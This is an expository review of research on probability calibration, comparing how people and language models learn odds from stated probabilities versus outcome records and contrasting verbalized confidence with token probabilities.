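People who learn odds from experience and ignore a rare event don't necessarily believe it is unlikely. In *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events*, Barron and Yechiam (2009) had 24 students choose between two buttons for 100 rounds. One button always took away 3 points. The other took away 20 points 15% of the time and otherwise nothing, so the average loss was the same. The students saw the results of both buttons after every round, and in the second half they also estimated the chance that the 20-point loss would come next.

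On average, the students estimated the chance of a loss at 27%, compared with the 16% they had observed. At 27%, the risky button would have lost them an average of 5.4 points a round, yet they chose it 80% of the time. Fifteen of the 24 students both overestimated the chance of a loss and chose as if it were less likely than it was, so the averages don't come from two different kinds of student. Right after a loss, the students chose more cautiously, even though their average estimate was lower, at 18% compared with 28% after other rounds.

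Szollosi, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Simultaneous Underweighting and Overestimation of Rare Events*, found the same result in three experiments but doubt that people act against their beliefs. Most of their participants seemed to see a pattern in the random outcomes and think they could predict when the loss would come. Someone might put the chance of a loss at 10% in eight rounds out of ten and at 95% in the other two, an average estimate of 27%. If this person picked the risky button in those eight rounds and the safe one in the other two, they would take the risk 80% of the time, and each choice would fit their estimate for that round.

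In these experiments, average estimates were closer to the true 15% among participants who made no choices and earned money only for accurate estimates. Participants paid for both their choices and their estimates still overestimated the chance of the loss. It is unclear whether the higher payment for accuracy or the absence of choices made the difference.

A person can also have both signals at once. In an experiment that Erev describes, people read that they could lose 1 for sure or take a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20. Before they saw any results, 51% chose the sure loss. After five rounds of feedback, they took the risk 65% of the time, although they had seen the odds from the start. Fantino and Navarro (2012), in *Description–experience Gaps*, reviewed other tasks, such as predicting a sequence of random events, and found that people with both descriptions and experience came closer to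 the best strategy than people with experience alone. So stated odds can help a learner who also sees outcomes, but a short run of outcomes can still change the learner's behaviour.

### Feedback about one's own calibration

In *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters* (Benson and Önkal, 1992), people made 55 probability forecasts in each of four sessions and received feedback before each of the last three. Some learned only the outcomes. Others received calibration feedback, which compares a person's forecasts with how often the events occurred. For example, it might show that events a person called 80% likely happened 60% of the time.

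Showing people only the outcomes had very little effect. Calibration feedback made people better calibrated and less prone to forecast too high. All of the improvement came between the second and third sessions.

People who learned only the outcomes could have worked out the calibration feedback themselves by grouping their forecasts by probability and counting how many in each group came true. Apparently people don't do this unprompted, and 55 forecasts would be hard to keep in memory. The experiment therefore shows that people need help to extract information that the outcomes already contain.

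Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, also found a sudden improvement. They trained people for 11 sessions, each with 200 probability assessments followed by detailed feedback. People learned a lot, but nearly all of the learning came right after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions showed the same pattern. About a third of participants used probabilities quite well on some tasks before any training.

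Such a quick gain suggests that people learned a simple correction, such as saying 70% wherever they would have said 80%. That correction would not help them tell likely events from unlikely ones. Benson and Önkal gave another group feedback on that ability, and it helped little more than outcomes alone. A simple correction should also work badly on questions where the original error was different. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found that the training carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others.

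Weather forecasters are the usual example of people who became calibrated on the job, and the meteorologist Allan Murphy and the statistician Robert Winkler did much of the early research on them. In *Calibration of Probabilities*, a review of research up to 1980, Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips judge these forecasters to be quite well calibrated and note their years of practice with probabilities. Brier's forecasters in 1950 had been much less well calibrated when they gave high probabilities. But the improvement doesn't show that seeing outcomes is enough by itself to make people calibrated. Forecasters learn within a day whether it rained, but weather services also score their forecasts, and the science of forecasting improved over those decades.

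Prompt feedback also matters for a mathematical reason. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) shows that people who learn every earlier outcome before making the next forecast should always expect to be calibrated, while people who must make all their forecasts first should expect it only if they regard the events as independent. The results for different seats in one election, for example, are not independent.

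### From people to trained models

A language model that trains on thousands of similar questions will not miss a 10% event, so the largest known cause of the gap in people, samples too small to include rare events, mostly disappears. The problem returns for rarer events. If something happens once in 1,000 cases and the training data contain 500 comparable questions, there is a 61% chance that none of them includes it. The model then learns from the outcomes that it never happens, whereas a stated probability of 0.1% would give the model the right value.

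Training can also give more weight to recent examples, though not for the reasons that people do. Suppose a learner moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new outcome. Its estimate is then about as noisy as a frequency calculated from the last 19 cases, however many it has seen. For a 10% event, the estimate will be too low more than half the time, just as most people who draw 20 times see the event no more often than expected. Developers usually make the steps smaller towards the end of training, so the learner averages over more cases.

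Outcome feedback alone failed in Benson and Önkal's experiment, but we can infer little from this about training with a proper scoring rule. Their forecasters had to notice for themselves that their 80% forecasts came true too rarely, whereas in training the gradient reflects that mismatch automatically. A model that reads a list of past outcomes in a prompt must itself count them and allow for the sample size, which is much closer to what the people in these experiments had to do.

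The gambling experiments also leave open whether a model's stated probabilities and its decisions would improve together. Based on the same 100 outcomes, Barron and Yechiam's students overestimated the probability of a rare event but made choices that implied too low a probability. A developer who wants a model to act sensibly on rare risks would have to test its choices as well as its stated probabilities.

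## Experiments with prompts: models shown stated odds or a record of outcomes

A developer can put either stated odds or a record of outcomes in a language model's prompt, without training the model. The prompt might state that a coin lands heads 70% of the time, or it might list the last hundred flips. Several groups have compared the two, mostly with gambles and coin flips taken from psychology.

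### Stated odds against a history of payoffs

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, asked 20 models to choose between pairs of gambles. One version of each question stated the odds. The other listed 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option, and the model had to work out the odds from those. The models only read these histories, whereas Hertwig and colleagues' students drew their own samples, so Ge and colleagues call the difference in choices between the two versions a description–history gap. They also gave the gambles to 360 people in the United States.

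The experiment used only three pairs of gambles, each also presented as a pair of losses. Ge and colleagues varied the order of the options and whether the model had to explain its choice. They asked each model the resulting 324 questions ten times each. They then correlated how often a model picked a given option with the choices of a hypothetical agent that always picks the option with the higher average payoff.

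The models fell into two groups. Frontier reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, chose much like the agent, with correlations between 0.86 and 1 for GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro. The correlations were below 0.5 for conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash, and 0.14 for people. The correlation for people is probably so low because Ge and colleagues picked gambles on which people tend to depart from expected value.

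Replacing the stated odds with a history changed the frontier reasoning models' choices only moderately, and those of GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 hardly at all. The conversational models chose much less like the agent when given histories, as did most of the open reasoning models, which are fairly small (7 to 32 billion parameters) and have downloadable weights. For example, a standard four-parameter model of risky choice fitted the answers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a correlation of 1.00 when the prompt stated the odds, but only 0.54 when it gave histories. People, in contrast, chose more like the agent when they read histories.

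Ge and colleagues attribute the split between the two groups to training in mathematical reasoning, because open models with that training were consistently closer to the agent than their conversational counterparts. They saw no systematic effect of the training stages after SFT, but their fitted values for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo reasoning model hint at one. When the prompt stated the odds, the parameter for how firmly the model chose between gains was already at its cap of 1,000 after SFT. When the prompt gave a record of outcomes, the parameter was only 22 after SFT and reached the cap one stage later. Using a record of outcomes may therefore take more training than using stated odds.

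### Whether the histories match the odds

The histories don't always match the stated odds exactly, which makes the comparison less clean. In the paper's illustration, a 70% chance of $100 becomes a history with 15 wins in 20, which is 75%. Such mismatches are common because Ge and colleagues drew the histories at random, and at 70% odds, fewer than one in five random histories of 20 outcomes would contain exactly 14 wins.

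They matter a lot for gambles as close as these:

| Option A | Option B | Average payoffs | Histories of 20 that favour the worse option | Histories of 100 that do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33 and 32.64 | 46% | 47% |
| 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for sure | 4,000 and 3,500 | 9% | under 1% |
| 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.70 and 0.80 | 41% | 34% |

The last two columns follow from the stated odds if the two options' histories are independent. In the first and third pairs, a model that averaged the payoffs perfectly would often pick the option with the worse stated odds. Ge and colleagues do not say whether their imaginary agent uses the stated odds or the histories. It probably uses the histories, because GPT-5.1 still agreed with it closely, and no model could recover the original odds from 20 payoffs.

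If so, the histories also made some choices easier. In the first pair, the stated averages differ by only 0.36, while the averages in a typical history of 20 differ by about 10. This could be one reason people did better with histories, but it is probably not the only one, because Klingebiel and Zhu's participants also chose the higher expected payoff more often when they read a record, and in that experiment the frequencies were identical. The conversational models did worse with histories even though the choices were easier, so their difficulty is probably real.

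It is less clear that these language models neglect rare events as people do when they learn from experience. Ge and colleagues fitted two versions of their model of risky choice. One version implied that DeepSeek-Chat gave rare events too much weight when it read histories of outcomes, and the other implied that it gave them too little. The three pairs of gambles tested are too few to settle this.

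Even perfect choices would be weak evidence of calibration. In the second pair, a model that maximizes its average payoff would take the gamble if it estimated the chance of winning at above 70%. The actual chance is 80%, so a model that estimated 72% and one that estimated 99% would both choose correctly, even though both estimates are wrong.

Asking for a one-sentence explanation brought most models' choices closer to the agent's, but asking for a mathematical explanation often undid part of the gain. A developer comparing stated odds with a record of outcomes should therefore keep the rest of the prompt the same.

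### Choosing a hundred times

In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (Horowitz and Plonsky, 2025), GPT-4o mini, Gemini-1.5 Flash and 110 people each chose between two options for 100 rounds and, after each round, saw what both options had paid. In some runs, the models had the earlier rounds only in the conversation history. In others, each new prompt also listed all of them.

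In one task, option A always paid 0. Option B paid 1 in nine rounds out of ten and lost 10 in the other, so it lost 0.1 per round on average. People chose B 71% of the time, and the models chose it 74% to 90% of the time, depending on the model and the format. In a second task, B usually lost 1 but paid 10 in one round out of ten, which made it the better option. People chose it 28% of the time and the models 14% to 49%. Judged by these averages, both people and models acted as if the rare event were less likely than it was.

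The models' round-by-round choices look quite different from people's. Immediately after a loss of 10, the models mostly avoided option B, but one round later they were choosing almost as if the loss had never happened. People were most willing to take B three rounds after the loss and then slowly became more cautious, which is the pattern Erev describes. Surprises also made people, but not the models, more likely to switch options, even to the one that had just lost 10.

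Horowitz and Plonsky tried to predict the choices by assuming that the chooser picks whichever option paid more in the last round. Across the four tasks, this rule matched 78% to 91% of the models' choices and 67% of people's. In the first task, the rule picks option B nine times out of ten, so the models could seem to neglect rare events simply because they relied only on the last round.

Listing the whole record in every prompt had a small and inconsistent benefit overall, although it should have made the average payoffs easy to compare. It helped in the two tasks without rare events for Gemini, which eventually learned to prefer the better option. Both models date from 2024 and had to answer with a single letter, so they could not write out any arithmetic. The results for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 suggest that newer models can use a record much better when they can calculate first.

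### Biased coins

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, measured probabilities instead of choices. They took the token probabilities that open models gave to "heads" and "tails" and compared them with the right ones using the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

For a coin, this distance is the gap between the actual probability of heads and the model's. If the coin lands heads 30% of the time and the model gives heads 70%, the distance is 0.4.

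Every model favoured heads when given no information about the coin. Gupta and colleagues then added a sentence stating how often the coin landed heads. The base models still gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80%, whatever the stated figure. Instruction-tuned models, trained further to follow requests, did slightly better, mainly when the stated figure was 0% or 100%.

Including actual flips in the prompt worked much better. As few as three brought the probabilities markedly closer to the coin's bias, and longer lists helped more, but some error remained even after 100 flips.

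Three flips give much less information than a sentence stating the exact odds. For a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, the frequency of heads in three flips has a standard error of 0.26. The flips can only have worked better than the sentence because the base models made so little use of the stated odds. One likely reason is that a base model learns to continue text, and a run of tails is a pattern it can continue directly.

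To see how the models used each new flip, Gupta and colleagues showed them a coin that changed halfway, from 75% heads to 25%. An ordinary Bayesian learner can follow a coin by keeping two counts, α for heads and β for tails. If it starts with no preference, both counts begin at 1. Each flip adds 1 to one of them, and the estimate is α / (α + β). The models' probabilities fitted better with a discount γ, which shrinks both counts before each new flip:

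α ← γα + 1 if heads, otherwise γα

β ← γβ + 1 if tails, otherwise γβ

After heads, heads, tails, the ordinary learner estimates 60%. With γ at 0.5 the estimate is 44%, because the latest flip counts for more.

The best-fitting γ was 0.88 for the base model Llama-3.1-8B and 0.47 for its instruction-tuned version. In the long run, a learner's estimate is about as noisy as the frequency in the last 16 flips when γ is 0.88, and in the last three when γ is 0.47. Gupta and colleagues think instruction tuning generally shortens a model's memory in this way. It did for Llama and Gemma, but for Mistral-7B γ rose from 0.69 to 0.91.

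They conclude that most of the error comes from the models' initial preference for heads and that the updating is sound. *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters* (2025) similarly attributes the error more to wrong assumptions about the process than to faulty updating. This seems to understate the fault in the updating when the coin never changes. A short memory helps when the coin may have changed, but with a fixed coin it leaves an error however many flips are listed.

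### Larger models and the same coins

Gupta and colleagues' main models date from 2023 and 2024 and had only about 2 to 8 billion parameters. In a separate test on the Pythia family, which runs up to 12 billion parameters, the larger models were no better. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven instruction-tuned models from 2024, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families.

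The models saw up to 100 flips of a coin with an unknown bias, and the prompt also gave the total number of heads and tails, so they did not have to count. A Bayesian learner with no initial preference would estimate the probability of heads as (1 + heads) / (2 + flips), or about 75% after 75 heads in 100 flips. The small models' estimates often stayed too close to 50%. The larger models distinguished the coins more clearly but often gave probabilities too close to 0 or 100%. Samanta and colleagues therefore call the close match that Gupta and colleagues found "highly circumstantial".

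The way the prompt grouped the flips also affected the model's error. Qwen 2.5 3B missed the Bayesian estimate by 26 percentage points on average when each flip came in its own message, by 15 points when they came in groups of ten, and by 18 points when all 100 came together. A learner that used only the counts would have given the same estimate in all three cases.

The larger models may have overshot even with an accurate estimate of the coin's bias. Their task was to predict the next flip, and the best single prediction for a coin that lands heads 75% of the time is heads, so a model could reasonably put nearly all its probability on heads.

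Another task in BayesBench tests inference and prediction separately. The model read a stranger's film ratings, estimated which of four types of viewer the stranger was, and predicted the rating of one more film. Larger Llama models identified the type of viewer better but gave worse probabilities for the rating. From the smallest model to the largest, the distance from the Bayesian answer fell from 0.61 to 0.45 for the type and rose from 0.28 to 0.53 for the rating. Some distance was inevitable because the Bayesian calculation used more detailed information about the types than the models had.

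These experiments don't show how well the same models would learn from outcomes in training. A history in a prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the next conversation starts with the same bias toward heads. The model also gets no score for its estimate, whereas it would in training with a proper scoring rule. A model that uses a list of flips badly could therefore still learn the right probability from training.

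### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

Both coin experiments measured the probability that a model would produce the word "heads" (or the letter standing for it). Stating the odds might have worked much better if the models had been asked for the chance of heads as a percentage.

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o in 200 separate requests to answer A with a 70% chance and B with a 30% chance. It answered A every time. When they asked it to describe the distribution instead, it gave 70% and 30%. Over five tasks of this kind, the average total variation distance from the target was 0.52 for the samples and 0.03 for the descriptions. When they swapped the two percentages, the model switched to B, so the instruction clearly did affect its answers.

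A model can describe these distributions by copying numbers from the prompt, so this test is easy. Jang and colleagues also used 100 questions from US opinion surveys, for which the model had to supply the numbers itself. When GPT-4o answered in the role of 100 different invented people, the distance from the real survey results was 0.46. Estimating the percentages directly was still more accurate, with a distance of 0.22, though far from perfect.

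Raising the temperature, a setting that makes the choice of tokens more random, could not fix the sampling. On some tasks, GPT-4o's most likely answer was more than a million times as probable as the next one. Getting a 70–30 split on those tasks would need a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI allows at most 2.

Much of the problem seems to come from the training that turns a base model into an assistant. In the three model families that Jang and colleagues compared, the base models had an average distance of about 0.2, and the instruction-tuned versions had between 0.34 and 0.54. In the OLMo-2 family, the distance grew at every stage, from 0.24 for the base model to 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and 0.44 after RLVR. Further training on ordinary text and code did not cause a similar increase in a Qwen model. Jang and colleagues point out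 that when training rewards only the single best answer, a model does best by giving that answer every time.

But base models aren't necessarily good at following stated odds. Gupta and colleagues' base models gave heads about 70% whatever odds the prompt stated, so they would look excellent if tested only on a 70% coin. Jang and colleagues used more varied targets, and every base model failed on the two targets that assigned unequal probabilities to five options.

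Much newer models still have difficulty sampling. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) told Gemini models to guard four servers by inspecting one at random on each request. If a model inspected each server equally often, an attacker who knew the inspection rates would succeed 75% of the time. An attacker who targeted the server the model inspected least would succeed 96.6% of the time against Gemini-3 Flash and 99.9% against Gemini-3.1 Pro. Frontier models did much better when the prompt supplied a random number for them to convert into a choice, so developers can often avoid the problem by generating the random number outside the model.

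Seeing its earlier draws also helps a model somewhat. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026), 10 of 11 models failed every statistical test when each draw came from a separate request. They passed some of the tests when they wrote many draws in one reply, because they could correct imbalances as they went.

The error can be large for rare events. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) told a small Qwen model that a coin lands heads 0.5% of the time, but its token probability for heads was 68%. Changing the prompt or the method of choosing tokens reduced this kind of error by at most 19%, while training lowered the token probability for heads on this coin to 4%.

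Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* that a model can repeat a coin's stated bias correctly while its token probabilities are far from it. The percentages a model states may therefore be a poor guide to its behaviour. This mismatch also affects sampling agreement as a measure of confidence. GPT-4o answered A in all 200 requests, so its sampling agreement was 100%, even though the prompt put the chance of A at 70% and the model could repeat that figure when asked.

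## Measurements of verbalized confidence against token probabilities

Pretraining is a form of outcome feedback, because the log score depends only on the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The training data has no labels giving "Paris" a 70% chance of coming next. If models can learn calibration from outcomes, base models should be calibrated, at least in their token probabilities. A proper score doesn't guarantee calibration by itself, so Nakkiran and colleagues worked out when to expect it and tested their prediction.

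### Why a base model should be calibrated

The base model in the earlier example puts 70% on answers that are right only 60% of the time. A simple correction is to multiply the probability of every wording of such an answer by 0.64, then rescale all the probabilities to add up to one. This turns 70% into 60% and lowers the average log penalty by about 0.02. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a language model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no correction of this kind would lower its penalty, extending a similar result by Błasiok and colleagues.

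They then assume that pretraining has already made every correction that is easy for the model to learn. Nobody has proved this for large language models, but it is a fairly weak assumption because it doesn't require the model to be the best possible. It also fits how language models are trained, since their developers, unlike many developers of image classifiers, watch the penalty on text the model hasn't trained on and stop training before it rises.

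A language model writes one token at a time, so to make the answer "Paris" less likely, it has to change its probabilities from the first token onwards, even when that token is "It" or "The". It can do this only if it can already estimate how likely it is to end up answering "Paris", but it does not need to know whether Paris is right. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model with such estimates needs only a small addition to its network to make this correction.

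The estimate is easy for a question about the capital of France but hard for a long arithmetic problem, which the model can answer only by working through the steps. So the argument predicts calibration for base models that answer immediately, but not for those that reason first. It also doesn't cover models that developers have trained further with rewards, because rewards replace the log score on which the proof depends.

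### Base models, instruction tuning and reasoning

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions. Each prompt began with five worked examples that showed the model whether to answer in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or after writing out its reasoning (a chain of thought). They measured confidence by sampling 50 answers to each question and calculating how often the answers agreed.

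Sampling agreement is closely related to token probability here because the samples came from the model's unmodified token probabilities. The share of samples that give an answer therefore estimates the total probability of all that answer's wordings.

| | Word, phrase or sentence | Chain of thought (mathematics only) |
|---|---|---|
| **Base models** | nearly always well calibrated | underconfident |
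| **Instruction-tuned models** | often overconfident | underconfident on school problems, overconfident on harder ones |

Even base models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated when they answered immediately, and more accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones.

Base models that reason first are underconfident because their wrong answers are spread out. Suppose 60% of the attempts at a problem reach the right answer and the other 40% reach many different wrong ones. The most common answer is then right nearly every time, but its share of the attempts is only 60%.

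To test the explanation more directly, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-ons for five Qwen2.5 base models to produce immediately the answers that the original model would eventually give, right or wrong. Where the add-on did this well, the original model tended to be well calibrated. The add-ons did worst for answers after a chain of thought and for the smallest model. This is good support for the theory, though it comes from one model family and one set of school mathematics problems.

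They also compared three versions of Mistral-7B and found that the base model and a version with SFT were better calibrated than a version also trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. This fits the theory, since SFT uses the same log score as pretraining. Jang and colleagues found that OLMo-2 got worse at following stated odds after SFT, but that test measures something else. Later training on rewards, including RLVR, favors concentrating probability on the model's best answer.

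Base models should also be miscalibrated wherever the text they learned from is systematically wrong. Nakkiran and colleagues expect this for TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. They did not test verbalized confidence.

### The disagreement of 2023 and 2024

Early studies tested whether a written percentage could replace a token probability. Tian and colleagues (2023) found that written percentages were better calibrated. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, points out that this advantage appeared in closed models trained on human preferences and answering short questions in English. Results for an open model, Llama-2-70B-Chat, were mixed.

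Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) tested five models on eight datasets in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* and reached a much less favourable conclusion. The models mostly wrote multiples of five between 80% and 100%, whether or not they were right. For GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Vicuna, the average ECE was above 0.377. Measuring confidence by the agreement among sampled answers did better than using the written numbers.

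These findings conflict less than they seem to. Tian and colleagues' result is relative, and a written percentage can be better calibrated than a badly overconfident alternative while still being poorly calibrated. The two groups also used different models, questions and prompts.

*Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2024) found token probabilities more reliable for less common questions. The two kinds of confidence rose together when averaged over groups of questions, but their correlation on individual questions was low. One GPT model showed a clear trend on one dataset and almost no relationship on another.

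### The same answers with a different winner

Part of the disagreement may come from how the measurements are made. Kim and Kang tested five open instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question sets, for 20 combinations. An answer's token probability depends on the text before it, and in each combination they varied only that text.

| Confidence score | ECE (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) |
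|---|---|---|
| Verbalized | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token probability after a bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token probability after the prompt that produced the answer | 0.308 | 0.757 |

Written confidence appears to rank answers much better than token probability when the prompt is the bare question, but the opposite appears true with the original prompt. In 8 of the 20 combinations, the method with the better AUROC changed by more than sampling error could explain, and the same was true of ECE.

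The two token rows have almost the same ECE, but their errors go in opposite directions. The token probabilities were lower than the models' accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations after a bare question, and higher in all 20 after the original prompt. Which prompt looks better calibrated therefore depends on how hard the questions are. The original prompt usually had the lower ECE when accuracy was above 50%, but never when accuracy was below 50%.

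Most of the change came from the instructions in the prompt. A model given only a question might start with a full sentence, so a bare "Paris" gets a low probability even if the model would certainly say Paris in some form. An instruction to give only a short guess removes much of this problem. To decide whether to trust an answer the model has just given, it makes sense to measure the answer's probability under the original prompt. Under that prompt, token probabilities ranked answers slightly better than the stated probabilities did.

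The effect also appeared in four larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters. It was weaker in base models and on multiple-choice questions, where the method with the higher AUROC never changed. This makes multiple-choice comparisons somewhat easier to trust.

### Newer comparisons on hard and easy questions

Karmakar and Chatterjee (*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, 2026) tested five instruction-tuned models on MMLU-Pro, a difficult set of questions with up to ten options each. They measured confidence from the rescaled probabilities of the answer letters, and also asked each model for a written confidence in a follow-up message.

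| Model | Accuracy | ECE, token probability | ECE, verbalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 16% | 0.497 | 0.783 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 26% | 0.315 | 0.673 |
| Phi-4-mini | 29% | 0.192 | 0.608 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23% | 0.085 | 0.625 |
| Mistral-7B | 28% | 0.125 | 0.707 |

Token probabilities were better calibrated than verbalized confidence for every model, though Gemma's were still very poorly calibrated. Llama's were quite well calibrated, so instruction tuning does not always ruin their calibration. Gemma's verbalized figures imply an average stated confidence of about 94% on questions it mostly got wrong.

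On four easier sets of questions, the written numbers usually had about the same ECE as the token probabilities, or a lower one. A model could produce this pattern by writing the same number every time. If it writes 94% after every answer, its ECE is 0.78 when 16% of its answers are right and 0.04 when 90% are. Its confidence looks well calibrated on easy questions, even though it gives no information about which answers are wrong. A developer who tests verbalized confidence only on easy questions could miss this problem.

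Grimbly found something similar when seven models answered the same multiple-choice questions in English and in 16 African languages, where their accuracy was about half as high. In the African languages, the ECE was 0.561 for verbalized confidence and 0.429 for token probability. In English the two were nearly equal. The models sometimes chose different answers under the two prompts, but verbalized confidence still had the higher error on questions where the answers agreed. On a second task, which asked whether one sentence follows from another, the difference in error was small.

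In English, the two signals had equal ECE, but token probability was more useful, with an AUROC of 0.82 against 0.71 for verbalized confidence. In the African languages, the AUROCs were 0.60 and 0.54, respectively. Grimbly also adjusted verbalized confidence to match each language's past results. This lowered its ECE to 0.04 but left its AUROC near chance, so it was calibrated but still almost uninformative.

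All of these models are small or fairly old by the standards of late 2026, and the newest systems may state their confidence more accurately. The comparison is also hard to repeat on closed models, because their providers often don't share token probabilities.

### Where verbalized confidence does as well or better

Token-based confidence doesn't always outperform written confidence. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked models from two families 100 trivia questions. Written confidence had AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937, against 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement with three further samples. The models made only nine and eight errors, so each error accounts for more than a tenth of the pairs of right and wrong answers used to calculate these figures. Agreement with three samples is also a crude measure, because it has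 only four possible levels.

Even so, their experiment shows a weakness of sampling. In six of the 17 errors, all the samples agreed with the wrong answer. A model that has learned a misconception will usually repeat it when asked again, so more samples wouldn't help with errors of this kind.

Sampling agreement also depends on the wording of the question. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, compared six answers to one wording with one answer to each of six paraphrases. With paraphrases, uncertainty better predicted whether an answer was right, and accuracy did not fall. A model may therefore give consistent answers to one wording of a question but much less consistent answers across paraphrases.

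Translation is a harder case for token probabilities, because a correct token may get a low probability only when synonyms would be equally good. Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense (2026), in *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues*, asked two models to judge individual words or tokens in their own translations from English into five languages. The written judgements found errors about as well as token probabilities or better, depending on the model, but no method did this well.

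The form of the written judgement made a large difference to calibration. For Llama3-70B, the word-level ECE was 0.24 when the model wrote a number and 0.09 when it chose one of six labels, from "very uncertain" to "very certain". Token probability had an ECE of 0.10. A measure of how widely the model spread its probability over the possible next tokens had the lowest ECE, at 0.05.

Marashian and colleagues found little or no correlation between the written and token-based scores. Since the two signals are about equally accurate and nearly unrelated, combining them might work better than using either alone. Meyer and colleagues found no reliable gain from combining written confidence with sampling agreement, but their data included so few errors that they could have missed a moderate gain.

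### How often a model gives an answer and how likely the answer is

Wagner and Abend (2026), in *Express Your Doubts*, argue that many of these comparisons rest on a confusion. Take a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A language model's probability for the word "heads" could reasonably be any of three things:

- the share of similar texts in which "heads" comes next, which might be more than 60% because people mention heads more often
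- 100%, if someone has asked the model for its single best prediction
- 60%, if the number should describe the coin

Only the third is a belief about the coin. The same distinction applies to questions of fact. If a model's best guess at someone's birthday has a 60% chance of being right, and a developer rewards the model for accuracy, the model should give that date every time. The date's token probability and sampling agreement should then both approach 100%. Wagner and Abend conclude that calling this overconfidence is a "category error", and recommend asking the model for the probability instead.

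This would explain why GPT-4o in Jang and colleagues' study could describe odds that its answers did not follow. The distinction also helps to explain why base models are different. When a base model reads five questions with correct answers and then a sixth question, the next answer in the text is probably correct too. If the model's best guess is right 60% of the time on a group of questions it can't tell apart, it minimises its log penalty by giving that guess a probability of 60%, so its chance of giving the answer equals the answer's chance of being right.

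Despite this argument, the token probabilities of instruction-tuned models still help separate right answers from wrong ones. A model that always gave its best guess with complete certainty would have an AUROC of 0.5. Kim and Kang's models scored 0.757 with the prompt that produced the answers, and Grimbly's scored 0.82 in English. Further training evidently changes the level of these probabilities more than it reduces the information in them. A developer can correct the level using a record of right and wrong answers, but Kim and Kang found that a correction fitted with one prompt does not carry over to another.

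Wagner and Abend accept that models often state poorly calibrated probabilities. They argue that a written 60% is at least the right kind of answer, so better training can improve it without conflicting with the aim of answering correctly. This is a reason to train verbalized confidence, but it doesn't show that the probabilities current models write are better than their token probabilities.

### Are written percentages only an imitation?

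The differences may arise because token probabilities come from experience, while written percentages come from the way people talk about confidence. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that a model has learned how people express confidence, but not how often they are right when they do.

Pretraining uses the same log score for token probabilities and verbalized confidence, but the outcomes it scores them against differ. When a text reads "The capital of Australia is Canberra", the outcome is the answer, which is usually true. When a text reads "I'm 90% sure it's Sydney", the outcome for the tokens of "90%" is that somebody wrote 90%. A model can reduce its penalty on those tokens by learning when people write 90%, whether or not those people are right.

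The stated confidence levels fit this explanation well. People like round numbers and seldom volunteer an answer they consider unlikely, and Xiong and colleagues' models wrote round numbers above 80%. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Gemma's average stated confidence of 94% on questions it mostly got wrong looks like the same pattern.

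Kim and Kang gave models an answer and asked only for the probability that it was correct. On average, the models rated the right answer just 5.6 percentage points higher than a plausible wrong one, and in 46% of pairs they gave both the same number. Replacing a correct spelling or name with the dataset's standard form raised confidence by 11 points. The models themselves usually used the standard form, so their written confidence may partly reflect how familiar an answer looks.

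Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, looked in the training data for the source of models' stated confidence. For each question, they retrieved ten training texts that resembled the question and answer, and ten that resembled the request for confidence. They estimated each text's influence on the stated confidence by comparing how training on the text and training on the model's reply would change the model. For OLMo2-13B, the texts resembling the confidence request had the greater influence more often. For OLMo2-7B, the texts resembling the question and answer did, by a ratio of 1.42 to 1.

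This evidence is weaker than it looks for either side. When Xia and colleagues left the written number out of the calculation, the ratios hardly changed (from 0.78 to 0.75 for the larger model and from 1.42 to 1.41 for the smaller one). They take this as a sign that the method is robust, but it could equally mean that the method measures what influences the whole exchange and does little to explain why the model wrote 90% rather than 60%.

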